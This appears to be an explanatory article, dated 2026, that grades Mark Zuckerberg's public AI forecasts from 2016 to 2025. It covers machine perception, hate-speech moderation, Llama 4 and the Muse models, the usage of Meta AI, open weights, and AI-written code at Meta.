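# Mark Zuckerberg's AI predictions from 2016 to 2025 and how they turned out

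## Forecasts of 2016 to 2018: machine perception, AI risk and content moderation

Mark Zuckerberg co-founded Facebook in 2004 and still runs it. The company renamed itself Meta in 2021 and also owns Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Few companies spend more on artificial intelligence. Since 2016 Zuckerberg has made public forecasts about AI, many with dates, on subjects from machine vision to superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence in every area).

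Zuckerberg's forecasts can do more harm than most people's when they are wrong, because special shares give him most of the votes at Meta and he can spend and hire according to his beliefs. Beliefs about AI also affect the staff. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, summarises an Ars Technica report from August 2026 on a Meta plan, since abandoned, to reorganise around AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little help). The plan included cutting some teams by 60 per cent.

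### What counts as a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires its exact words and the period in which the speaker said the event would occur. It also matters who controls the outcome. Zuckerberg is mostly announcing a decision when he says how many people Facebook will employ by December. Correctly predicting that computers will hear better than people is more impressive, because that is a claim about a whole field of research.

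A forecast is *met* if the event happened within the forecast's time window and *met late* if it happened afterwards. It is *partly met* if only part of it, or a weaker version, came true in time, and *missed* if nothing close to it happened in time. Other statements are *too vague to score*, usually because they name no date, or no event that two people could agree had happened.

It seems better to record missed goals as missed goals and leave them out of the forecasting score. A chief executive can sincerely aim at something while privately giving it one chance in five, so falling short shows that the aim was ambitious, not that a belief about the future was false. Reaching an easy target doesn't demonstrate foresight either. There is a decent argument for grading goals anyway, because executives announce them partly to shape what investors and employees expect, and never grading them gives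 executives an easy way to sound prophetic. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), an online list of 29 failed forecasts, follows that reasoning and grades corporate targets on the stated number and date.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054; by Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb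 is that what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. So it is ordinary for someone in Zuckerberg's position if a short-range forecast takes two or three times as long as he said to come true. The rule is less useful for his earliest forecasts, which were for five to ten years ahead.

### Seeing, hearing and language

On Facebook's first-quarter earnings call on 27 April 2016, an analyst asked where machine learning might show up in the company's products over the next few years. Zuckerberg replied that the main focus was building computer services with better perception than people have, naming seeing, hearing and language. He thought it "possible to get to the point in the next five to 10 years" at which computers would be "better than people at each of those things". But he added, "That doesn't mean that the computers will be thinking or be generally better."

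Read strictly, the April remark is hardly a forecast, because it only called the event possible. But Zuckerberg soon treated it as more than that. In December 2016, *Building Jarvis* (Zuckerberg, 2016; reposted in full by the magazine Dwell as *Mark Zuckerberg Introduces His Smart Butler, Jarvis, to the World*) described a home assistant that he had programmed in about 100 hours to run his lights, music and front door. In it he referred back to an earlier prediction that "within 5-10 years we'll have AI systems that are more accurate than people" at each of the senses, now including touch, and said the year's work had made him more confident. If he regarded the April remark as a prediction, it is fair to grade it as one. Its window closed in April 2026.

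**Zuckerberg's forecast for vision was partly met.** Machines had beaten people at one narrow visual task before he made it. In 2015 a Microsoft network failed to include the right label in its top five guesses for 3.57 per cent of the pictures in the ImageNet contest, compared with 5.1 per cent for a practised human volunteer. But machines have not clearly surpassed people at vision in general. *BabyVision*, a benchmark released in January 2026, consists of visual puzzles that need very little language, such as following a line through a tangle or spotting a small difference between shapes. Adults averaged 94.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the comparison, scored 49.7 per cent, below the six-year-olds.

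**The hearing forecast was partly met.** Zuckerberg wrote in *Building Jarvis* that no AI system yet understood conversational speech. His explanation, which has held up well, was that a recogniser trained on people talking to a search engine does worse on people talking to each other. Two months earlier, Microsoft had reported an error rate of 5.9 per cent on recorded telephone conversations, level with professional transcribers. Machines were therefore already close to people on clean recordings, but noisy speech was harder. In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (2024), Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff compared British listeners with several systems on speech made difficult by face masks and background noise. The largest version of OpenAI's Whisper beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise. That comes close to meeting the forecast for speech,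 but hearing includes much besides words.

**The forecast for language was met**, and it is the clearest success of the three. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had judges hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, judges chose it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Passing for a person is not quite the same as outperforming one, but by April 2026 the best models could read, summarise and translate across more languages and subjects than any individual can. Native speakers still have an advantage in languages with little written text.

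The forecast was partly met. Zuckerberg said "each of those things", so a shortfall in any one of them keeps the forecast from being fully met. Touch, which he added in December, is too vague to score because researchers have no standard test comparing machine touch with human touch.

The limit Zuckerberg predicted for AI has held up less well than his forecast of its progress. He didn't expect computers to become "generally better", and he wrote in December that researchers still had no idea how to carry an idea from one domain into a completely different one. He guessed that another 1,000 hours of work wouldn't give him a system that could learn entirely new skills by itself unless he made a fundamental breakthrough. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026. Zuckerberg had changed his mind well before then, and in 2024 he made general intelligence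 a stated aim of Meta.

Zuckerberg made a second forecast in the same answer on the earnings call. At the time, Facebook ranked posts mainly by signals such as who a user's friends were, because its software couldn't tell what a photo, video or article was about. He thought it would be able to in "a five or 10-year period", and that Facebook could then show people interesting things from strangers. This forecast came true. In April 2024 he told investors that Meta's recommendation system supplied about 30 per cent of posts in the Facebook feed and more than half of what people saw on Instagram. By then, models that describe photos and videos were common. Facebook largely controlled the outcome, which makes the forecast's success less surprising. It also controlled the first product he mentioned, an app called Moments that used face recognition to share photos among friends. Although the technology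 worked, Facebook closed the app in 2019 and, amid privacy concerns, shut down its face recognition system in 2021.

### How the wording changes the verdict

Reporters altered Zuckerberg's April 2016 remark within days. BigDATAwire's *AI to Surpass Human Perception in 5 to 10 Years, Zuckerberg Says* (2016) changed "possible" to "will". CIO's *Zuckerberg sees 'better than human' AI in next 10 years* also presented the possibility as an expectation, but kept his warning that computers would remain limited in other areas. Omar Sohail, in *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks That AI Will Start Outperforming Humans*, reversed the warning under a subheading about future applications developing their own form of thinking.

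A different alteration has lasted longer. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, lists Zuckerberg's 2016 prediction, due in 2026, as falsified. Its quotation of him lists vision, hearing, language and finally "general cognition". The Archive's reason for the verdict is that AI beats people on narrow benchmarks but not across all four areas, and that general cognition in particular remains open. The entry cites *Building Jarvis* and a follow-up question session as its source.

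Those words aren't in *Building Jarvis*, which suggests the opposite. Fortune (2016) took from the note that AI still needed a good deal of human guidance. Business Insider India's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Facebook to become better than you at hearing* (2015) traces the words to a November 2015 interview with Fast Company, in which Zuckerberg introduced the whole list as "one of our goals for the next five to 10 years". He also used the word "goal" in a Facebook question session, which Afflictor's *Our Goal Is To Build AI Systems That Are Better Than Humans* reproduces.

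| Date | What Zuckerberg said | Kind of statement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | "One of our goals": vision, hearing, language, general cognition | Goal | Not scored |
| April 2016 | "Possible" in five to ten years: seeing, hearing, language; no thinking | Weak forecast | Partly met |
| December 2016 | "We'll have" it in five to ten years: the senses, including touch, and language | Firm forecast | Partly met; touch too vague |

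Correcting the date doesn't help Zuckerberg, because it makes the deadline earlier, in November 2025. The 2015 sentence would be a miss if graded as a forecast, at least on vision, but the word "goals" changes that result. The Archive notes that he framed it as a corporate research goal but still marks the entry as falsified. Keenable also counts him among the misses, while conceding that his item "was framed as a goal".

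A tracker's choice of test can also shift its verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers 12 forecasts, none of them Zuckerberg's, and states what would count as success for each. This is good practice and makes the choices visible. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The Ledger grades him on whether the number of radiologists fell. It rose by 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023, so he failed that test, although his prediction was about skill rather than jobs.

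### The argument with Elon Musk

In July 2017 Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. A week later, Zuckerberg took a question about such warnings during a live video from his garden. He said he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called doing so "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

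Very few of these claims can be scored. Zuckerberg dated one of them, saying that AI would bring many improvements to the quality of people's lives in the next five to ten years, and he mentioned safer cars and better diagnosis. The window runs to July 2027, but the forecast is too vague to score because almost any useful product would count as an improvement. Musk's warning had no date, so the absence of a disaster by 2026 doesn't refute it.

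The rest of the disagreement was over how to act on a small or unknown chance of catastrophe. Zuckerberg stressed the people who would die in car crashes if fear slowed the technology down, while Musk wanted regulation in advance because nobody could reverse the harm afterwards. Two people could agree on the probabilities and still disagree about this. Whether it is irresponsible to raise an alarm depends partly on whether the alarm is justified, which neither man could show in 2017. Zuckerberg has since changed his tone, acknowledging new safety concerns in his 2025 letter on superintelligence.

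### Hate speech

In April 2018 Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Senators also pressed him on hate speech, especially in Myanmar, where posts had incited violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. He said software already worked against terrorist propaganda. On hate speech, the Washington Examiner quoted him as "optimistic that over a five to 10 year period we'll have AI tools" that could handle "some of the nuances" of language and so flag posts more accurately.

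This is a modest claim, and reporters again exaggerated it. The Times of Israel reported that he predicted tools to stop hate speech before it spreads. The Washington Post counted about 23 references to AI in five hours of testimony and complained, in an article carried by the South China Morning Post, that he couldn't say when or how AI would solve Facebook's problems. The complaint was fair about how, but he had given a timeframe, which runs until April 2028.

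According to the hearing record published by the U.S. Congress, he also said that Facebook had about 15,000 people working on security and content review and promised that it would have more than 20,000 by the end of the year. Facebook passed 20,000 in 2018, so the forecast was met, though it was only a hiring plan.

Facebook's own figures at first suggested rapid progress on detection. Of the hate speech that the company removed in early 2018, its software found 38 per cent before any user reported it. By the end of 2020 the share was about 97 per cent. This measure overstates the software's success because it excludes posts that Facebook never removed. Internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 included an estimate that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5 per cent of hate on the platform. Facebook preferred to cite how often people saw such posts,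 which fell from about ten in every 10,000 views in the third quarter of 2020 to about two in early 2022.

Zuckerberg had forecast accuracy, which none of those numbers measures. Inverse reported that he told the senators Facebook would make more errors than he liked until it had automated more of the work. In January 2025 Meta said nearly the opposite. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that using automated systems to scan for every kind of violation had produced "too many mistakes", as quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Zuckerberg announced that the filters would focus on illegal and severe violations, and that Meta would wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. The filters would also "require much higher confidence before taking down content", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to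 Automated Content Moderation*.

Meta's removals of hateful conduct from Facebook and Instagram soon fell, to 3.4 million pieces in the first quarter of 2025 from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the amount of violating content people saw stayed largely unchanged in most areas. If that is right, much of what the filters had been removing was harmless or barely seen, which gives little reason to think they could detect nuance even in 2024. But Meta had also loosened its hate speech rules in the same month, so fewer posts counted as violations and the two periods aren't strictly comparable.

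The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that Meta could stop enforcement in 97 per cent of key areas, including hate speech. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told Fortune (2025) that the company's retreat from proactive enforcement worried him more than the end of fact-checking, which had drawn most of the attention.

Meanwhile, the tools improved. When Meta announced in January 2025 that it was cutting back the old filters, it also said it had begun using large language models for a second check on some posts before removing them, which is close to what Zuckerberg described in 2018. In March 2026 Meta said it would give newer AI systems more of its enforcement work and rely less on outside contractors. The forecast is partly met for now. Software that can weigh context exists and Meta uses it, but the company has stopped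 searching proactively for much of the speech that the software was meant to judge. Error rates for hate speech alone, from before and after the newer models took over, would be enough to settle by 2028 whether the forecast was met.

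## Forecasts about Meta's models and its assistant, 2024 and 2025

On 18 January 2024 Zuckerberg announced in an Instagram video that Meta was trying to build general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can. His caption, which VentureBeat reproduced, described a long-term vision to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly, and make it widely available". He usually uses "open source" to mean publishing a model's weights, the trained parameters that let other people run and modify the model.

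Some of the announcement was concrete, but those parts were decisions rather than forecasts. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, reported that Meta was training Llama 3, the next of its open-weight language models, and was merging its research lab with the group that built its AI products. Zuckerberg set no date for the central aim, general intelligence, and when The Verge asked him what the term meant, he said he didn't have a "one-sentence, pithy definition". Axios' *Meta's "general intelligence" quest* (2024) pointed out that nobody else in the industry had an agreed test for it either. The aim is too vague to score, because nothing Zuckerberg said in 2024 would settle a disagreement over whether, for example, the best models of December 2026 had achieved it.

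The vagueness probably didn't bother Zuckerberg, because the announcement was partly meant to recruit researchers. He told The Verge that many of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems, and Kahn thought much of the message was for them. Meta also had to overcome a reputation for skepticism about artificial general intelligence. Jerome Pesenti, its vice president of AI until 2022, had dismissed the idea as "technobabble". The week of the announcement, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said he would be happy to get something as smart as a cat by the end of his career.

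### Llama 4

In an open letter of July 2024, Zuckerberg compared open-source AI models to Linux, the free operating system that overtook its commercial rivals. From 2025, he wrote, "we expect future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry". The July 2025 article *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* quotes this forecast.

He repeated the forecast in a Facebook post on 24 January 2025. According to AIN's *Facebook parent company CEO Mark Zuckerberg announces $60B- $65B investment* (2025), he expected that in 2025 Meta AI, the assistant built into Meta's apps, would be "the leading assistant serving more than 1 billion people" and that Llama 4 would "become the leading state of the art model". The post also promised an AI engineer. Five days later he was more careful with investors. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference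 Call* (2025), he said this could "very well be the year" in which Llama and open source became the most advanced and widely used models, and he described leading as the "goal" for Llama 4. Those remarks alone might not justify scoring him, but "I expect" is a forecast, and he had now made it twice.

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Later that month, in *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Zuckerberg that Maverick ranked 35th on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Patel added that OpenAI and Google models in the same class seemed to beat Maverick on several major benchmarks.

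Zuckerberg replied that such rankings often test things ordinary users never ask for, that chasing them had "led us astray", and that many are "quite easily gameable". He said, for example, that his team had found it fairly easy to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top of the Arena, but that the released version had no such tuning.

He was right about the ranking, and some of the best evidence came from Meta. When it launched Llama 4, Meta advertised a second-place Arena score from an experimental version it hadn't released. The site's operators said Meta should have made that clearer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the site before the launch. In January 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that the company had "fudged" the Llama 4 results "a little bit".

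The January 2025 forecast still missed, because Maverick trailed on other benchmarks as well as the Arena. When Patel asked for a measure on which Llama 4 should come first, Zuckerberg named the value that people got from it inside Meta AI. Patel objected that nobody could compare that with other models. Zuckerberg thought Meta might be able to by running rival models itself, but then only Meta could find out whether Llama 4 led. The forecast in the July 2024 letter also missed, and Llama is very unlikely to fulfill it late, because Meta replaced the family with new models called Muse in April 2026.

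In the same interview Zuckerberg described three more Llama 4 models:

- Behemoth, with more than two trillion parameters, was "coming up" and would be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier", that is, about as capable as the best in the world.
- "Little Llama", a small model of about the size that had been most popular in the Llama 3 family, would come "probably over the next few months".
- A reasoning model, which would work through a problem at length before answering, would come out "at some point".

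Meta released none of the three before it moved on to Muse. Only Little Llama had a deadline, but it seems fair to count all three as misses, since "at some point" can't reasonably mean after the model family has ended. These misses are also more embarrassing than the forecast about leading the industry, because Zuckerberg could see how his own company's training runs were going but couldn't control what OpenAI or Google would release in 2025.

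### The most used assistant

His forecasts about Meta AI did better. In Meta's results for the second quarter of 2024, he said that Meta AI was "on track to be the most used AI assistant" worldwide by the end of the year (Meta, 2024). Fortune (2024) complained that he hadn't explained what counted as an assistant, and that rivals' numbers were hardly comparable. Google, for example, had reported how many people signed up to try the paid version of its assistant, Gemini, and how many used products that included Gemini models, but neither number measures how many people use an assistant.

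Zuckerberg said on the January 2025 call that more people already used Meta AI than any other assistant, and Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said it had more than 700 million monthly users. OpenAI had reported 300 million weekly users of ChatGPT in December 2024. ChatGPT's monthly total must have been higher, since it includes everyone who used the product in any week of the month, but it was probably no more than 600 million. Zuckerberg was therefore probably right about the number of users.

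But "most used" can also refer to the amount of use, which monthly user counts don't measure. Meta put the assistant inside apps that billions of people already opened every day. Someone who asks it one question in WhatsApp while looking for a friend's message counts as a monthly user, just like someone who talks to it for hours. By contrast, most people have to deliberately open ChatGPT's app or website to use it. When Patel referred to a billion users of the Meta AI app, which was only just launching, Zuckerberg corrected him: "Not the app." He said people mostly used the assistant in WhatsApp and mostly outside the United States.

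| Product | Users | Counted over | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, all apps | More than 700 million | A month | January 2025 |
| ChatGPT | 400 million | A week | February 2025 |
| Meta AI, all apps | 1 billion | A month | May 2025 |
| ChatGPT | 800 million | A week | October 2025 |
| Gemini app | 650 million | A month | October 2025 |
| Meta AI, separate app | About 2.7 million | A day | October 2025 |

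The companies supplied all of these figures except the last. Similarweb, a firm that measures internet traffic, estimated that one just after a new video feed had sharply increased the app's use. A daily count is always lower than a monthly one, but not usually by a factor of several hundred, so only a small share of Meta AI's billion users can have been choosing the app.

The forecast that Meta AI would be the most used assistant by the end of 2024 was partly met. It probably had the widest reach by then, but that doesn't mean it was used the most.

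The January 2025 forecast was also partly met. Meta AI reached a billion monthly users by May, but it is much more doubtful that it was "the leading assistant". By October ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and its monthly total may well have passed a billion. Zuckerberg had also told investors that a service that reaches such a scale "usually develops a durable long-term advantage". Any such advantage did not prevent ChatGPT from doubling its weekly users in eight months.

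In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that the number of people using the assistant each day had risen by 60 per cent since Meta rebuilt it around Muse Spark, the first of the new models, but he didn't give the starting number. People still used it most on WhatsApp. Sign-ups for Muse, a separate personal agent that Meta launched in August 2026, are a better measure of deliberate use. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported that Muse had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by October. That's a good start for a two-month-old product, and about a hundredth of the number Meta gives for the assistant, which comes already installed in people's apps.

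### Open models and closed ones

Zuckerberg also predicted that open-source models would overtake closed ones as the most used in 2025, and he told Patel that this was "generally on track to be true". He was pleased that Llama was no longer alone, and he mentioned the progress of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models are open.

Open models didn't overtake closed ones in usage. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, studied its traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and reported in December 2025 that open models handled about a third of the text by the end of the year. Menlo Ventures put their share among businesses at 11 per cent in 2025, down from 19 per cent the year before. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which makes closed models, so it has an interest in that result. OpenRouter's customers like to switch between models and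 probably use open ones more than most developers do.

Zuckerberg's forecast that open models would be the "most used" was wrong on the available measures of how much work the models did, which put closed models well ahead. However, neither study covers models that companies run privately on their own machines, and being able to do that is a main reason to want an open model. Open and closed models may also have been fairly close in the number of people they reached, since Meta AI ran on Llama (Fortune, 2024) and had a billion monthly users. The growth in open models that Zuckerberg had noticed was real, but much of it came from Chinese models and little from Llama.

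### Reaching the frontier

By July 2025 Zuckerberg had hired a new team under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. On that month's earnings call, Zuckerberg said Meta was working on models that would push the frontier in "the next year or so". He also reported good progress on Llama 4.1 and 4.2, which Meta never released.

Muse Spark came out nine months later, in April 2026. Meta said it significantly narrowed the gap with rivals, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). Hannah Murphy of the Financial Times called it Meta's most credible model yet, but reported doubts that Wang could close the gap. In July, Meta said that an update, Muse Spark 1.1, beat Google's latest Gemini at coding and reasoning and surpassed older OpenAI and Anthropic models in some areas. Fortune (2026) noted that Meta did not compare the update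 with those two companies' newest models. That month, Alex Kantrowitz asked Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, why a company with so much computing power and so many good researchers still had no leading model. Bosworth answered that it also takes great data, and said Meta was renting models from competitors in the meantime.

So Meta wasn't at the frontier exactly a year after the forecast. By September, Wang was describing another update, Muse Spark 1.3, as "very competitive with frontier models" (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). On 12 October, Meta launched Muse Wonder and a more capable version, Muse Wonder Full. Wang called them "true frontier models", and Meta's published benchmarks showed them matching or beating the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Fried, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI,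 Anthropic*, 2026). The launch came between 14 and 15 months after the forecast, which just about fits "a year or so".

An independent comparison was less favourable. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, published the same month, the firm gave Anthropic's model 65. The comparison is a little harsh because Fable 5.2 is newer and the 44 doesn't cover Wonder Full, but those differences are unlikely to account for all 21 points.

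After Llama 4, it is reasonable to ask whether Meta's own benchmarks overstate its models' abilities. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares each model's score on the kinds of task Meta trained it for with its score on other kinds. Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict, which suggests that its abilities generalize better beyond the tasks it was trained on. But the paper compares it only with Spark, so the result shows that Meta improved on its own earlier work, not how Wonder Full compares with other companies' models.

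Zuckerberg's use of the word "frontier" is another reason for caution. In July 2024 he called the largest Llama 3.1 model "the first frontier-level open source AI model". In April 2025 he said Behemoth would be the first one at the frontier. In October 2026 Meta (2026) quoted him calling Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". If Muse Wonder was Meta's first frontier model, he exaggerated in July 2024.

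Zuckerberg's July 2025 forecast has been partly met. Within the time he gave, Meta recovered from a failed model family and built one that leads on some agent tasks in Meta's own tests. But Muse Wonder's scores from Artificial Analysis are well below those of the best models. Strong independent results for Wonder Full could improve this verdict, but only if they are for the version Meta released in October.

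### From open weights to paid access

Zuckerberg never promised to publish everything. The January 2024 caption included the word "responsibly", and in an April 2024 interview he told Patel that Meta would hold a model back if its abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. Still, in his July 2024 letter he argued for openness as a general policy, on grounds of safety as well as business. He wrote that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue, because the company didn't make its money by selling access to models.

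A year later, Zuckerberg was more cautious about open source. In his July 2025 letter on superintelligence, he wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama and reported his promise that the Muse family would include new open models. He kept that promise in August, when Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer. In an essay that month, covered by Fortune (2026), he warned against concentrating control of superintelligence and presented open source as the fairer path.

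Critics and market analysts say Meta's reason for the closed models is money. In an August article on Glimmer, Fortune (2026) recalled that Llama had given Meta influence over developers while rivals earned more revenue by charging for access. Slashdot's *Will Meta's $14 Billion Bet on AI Ever Pay Off?*, a summary of a CNBC report, quotes an analyst who wanted more proof of "both adoption and commercialization". By July 2026 Li was telling investors that selling access to Meta's models was a new source of revenue. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument for open models then becomes an argument against them, because giving away the weights undercuts a company that sells access.

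The timing of Glimmer's release also favours the commercial explanation. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) described Glimmer as nearly identical to Muse Spark, which stayed closed. If Spark's abilities were too dangerous to publish in April, it is hard to see why a near copy was safe in August. Meta may have needed those months for testing, or the small differences between the two models may have mattered for safety. But by Meta's own account Spark was still catching up with its rivals, so a safety concern about superintelligence is an odd reason to withhold it.

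The two explanations are harder to tell apart for Muse Wonder, since it is both Meta's most capable model and the easiest to charge for. Developers pay to use it through Meta's programming interface, only subscribers to Meta's coding tool can use Wonder Full, and paying customers will be the first to get Wonder in the Muse agent. Fried reported that Meta wouldn't say whether it would open any of the Wonder family, although Wang said, "We're still committed to open source." If Meta publishes Wonder's weights as soon as a better model replaces it in the paid products, that will look more like a commercial decision than a judgement about danger.

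## Forecasts that AI would write Meta's code

Zuckerberg promised an AI engineer in his January 2025 post. He made three other, more precise forecasts about AI and programming that year, and reporters and critics have tended to treat them as one.

He made the first forecast on Joe Rogan's podcast on 10 January. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* (2025) quotes him as saying that "probably in 2025" Meta and the other companies working on the problem would "have an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer". He was predicting what AI would be able to do, not how much it would be used, and he told Rogan that such a system would be very expensive to run at first.

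The next forecast came on 29 April at LlamaCon, Meta's first conference for AI developers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that software had written perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of the code in his company's repositories, and asked about Meta. According to GeekWire (2025), Zuckerberg had no comparable number. He answered that Meta was focused on building an AI engineer to advance Llama, and that its bet was that "in the next year, probably, I don't know, maybe half the development" would be done by AI. The description of The Manila Times' video clip *Meta & Microsoft CEOs discuss AI overtaking software creation* (2025) applied the forecast to all of Meta's software development. That reading has some basis, since Nadella had asked about the whole company, but Zuckerberg's previous sentence was about Llama, and GeekWire also took him to mean Llama.

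In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel that came out the same day, Zuckerberg guessed that "sometime in the next 12 to 18 months" AI would be writing "most of the code that's going toward these efforts". He had just said that Meta was building agents to advance "Llama research specifically", not a general tool for developers. He had in mind an agent that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and writes "higher quality code than the average very good person on the team", rather than autocomplete, which finishes code that a person has started. Patel titled the episode "AI will write most Meta code in 18 months", and Engadget's headline also extended the claim to Meta's code in general.

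| Occasion | What would have to happen | Window closed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan podcast | Meta and its rivals have an AI comparable to a mid-level engineer | December 2025 | Partly met |
| LlamaCon | AI does about half of Llama development | April 2026 | Too vague to score |
| Patel interview | AI agents write most of the code for Llama research | October 2026 | Probably met |

It seems fair to apply both Llama forecasts to Muse, Llama's successor, because Zuckerberg was predicting how Meta would build its models, whatever they were called.

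### The charge of moving the goalposts

Engadget compared the Rogan and Patel forecasts and wrote, "Notice how the goal posts have moved." According to Engadget, Zuckerberg said in January that agents able to replace most human programmers were within reach, but by April he was saying they wouldn't arrive until mid-2026 at the earliest.

The charge is mostly wrong. Zuckerberg had told Rogan that an AI with roughly the skill of a mid-level engineer would exist in 2025, not that it would replace most programmers that year. Before such a system can write most of a company's code, somebody has to connect it to the company's tools, pay for the computing and persuade people to trust it, which takes time. His forecast that the capability would exist in December 2025 is therefore consistent with his forecast that AI would write most of one research group's code between April and October 2026. The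 system he described to Patel was also better than a mid-level engineer, so a later date for it isn't a retreat.

Engadget had a stronger case when it called such predictions "at best, advertisements". LlamaCon was a sales event, and a remark like "I don't know, maybe half" can make headlines without committing the speaker to much. However, Zuckerberg's later decisions suggest he believed what he said. In January 2026, he began planning to reorganise Meta around AI agents.

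### A mid-level engineer by the end of 2025

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, probably has the most useful measure of this capability. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then estimates the model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model fails half the time.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at about four hours and 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under two hours to more than 20. In November 2026, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of tasks.

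An AI that could do half of the half-day jobs people gave it was already very useful at the end of 2025, but a mid-level engineer who failed that often would soon lose the job. When METR required an 80 per cent success rate, Opus 4.5's time horizon fell to 27 minutes. METR's tasks are also tidier than most engineering work, with clear instructions and checkable answers. A mid-level engineer at Meta has to know a huge body of old code and work out what colleagues want.

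But a model's failures cost less than a person's, so an engineer can run an agent several times, throw away the bad attempts and still be better off. The industry could therefore be judged to have met the Rogan forecast on time or, by a stricter standard, some months late. By November 2026 there was much less to dispute, because METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

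The forecast is harder to defend for Meta itself, which it mentioned first ("we at Meta"). At the end of 2025 the best model Meta had released was still Llama 4. In *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation*, Mann reported that Meta was trying to stop relying on expensive coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*, he reported that in August 2026 Meta was asking thousands of engineers to use its own agent, MetaCode, partly to improve it. A vice president had asked engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week with it. MetaCode probably wasn't yet doing much of the coding if engineers had to be asked for one change a week.

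Zuckerberg's forecast was partly met. By the end of 2025, other companies had come close to building the AI engineer he described, but Meta had not. Meta could "have" one only by renting it from another company. Most of Rogan's listeners would not have understood the forecast that way, and Meta was telling investors at the time that it would build the leading models itself.

### How much of Meta's code AI writes

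Meta doesn't appear to have published the share of its code that AI writes. On the January 2026 earnings call, Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said output per engineer had risen by 30 per cent since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents. A company could have the same increase whether AI wrote a fifth of its code or nearly all of it.

Accounts of Meta's internal targets often give a range of 65 to 80 per cent. They go back to documents that Business Insider reported on in March 2026, and the numbers in that range measure different things:

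- In the organisation that builds Meta's creative tools, managers wanted 65 per cent of engineers to write more than 75 per cent of their committed code with AI in the first half of 2026, according to The Week's *How aggressive is Mark Zuckerberg's AI-native push for Meta* (2026). Committed code is code that an engineer has saved to a project's tracked record.
- The Scalable Machine Learning organisation, which works on AI models and infrastructure, had a goal of 50 to 80 per cent "AI-assisted" code by February 2026.
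- Meta's central product teams had a goal for late 2025 that agents would assist with 55 per cent of code changes, as People Matters reported.
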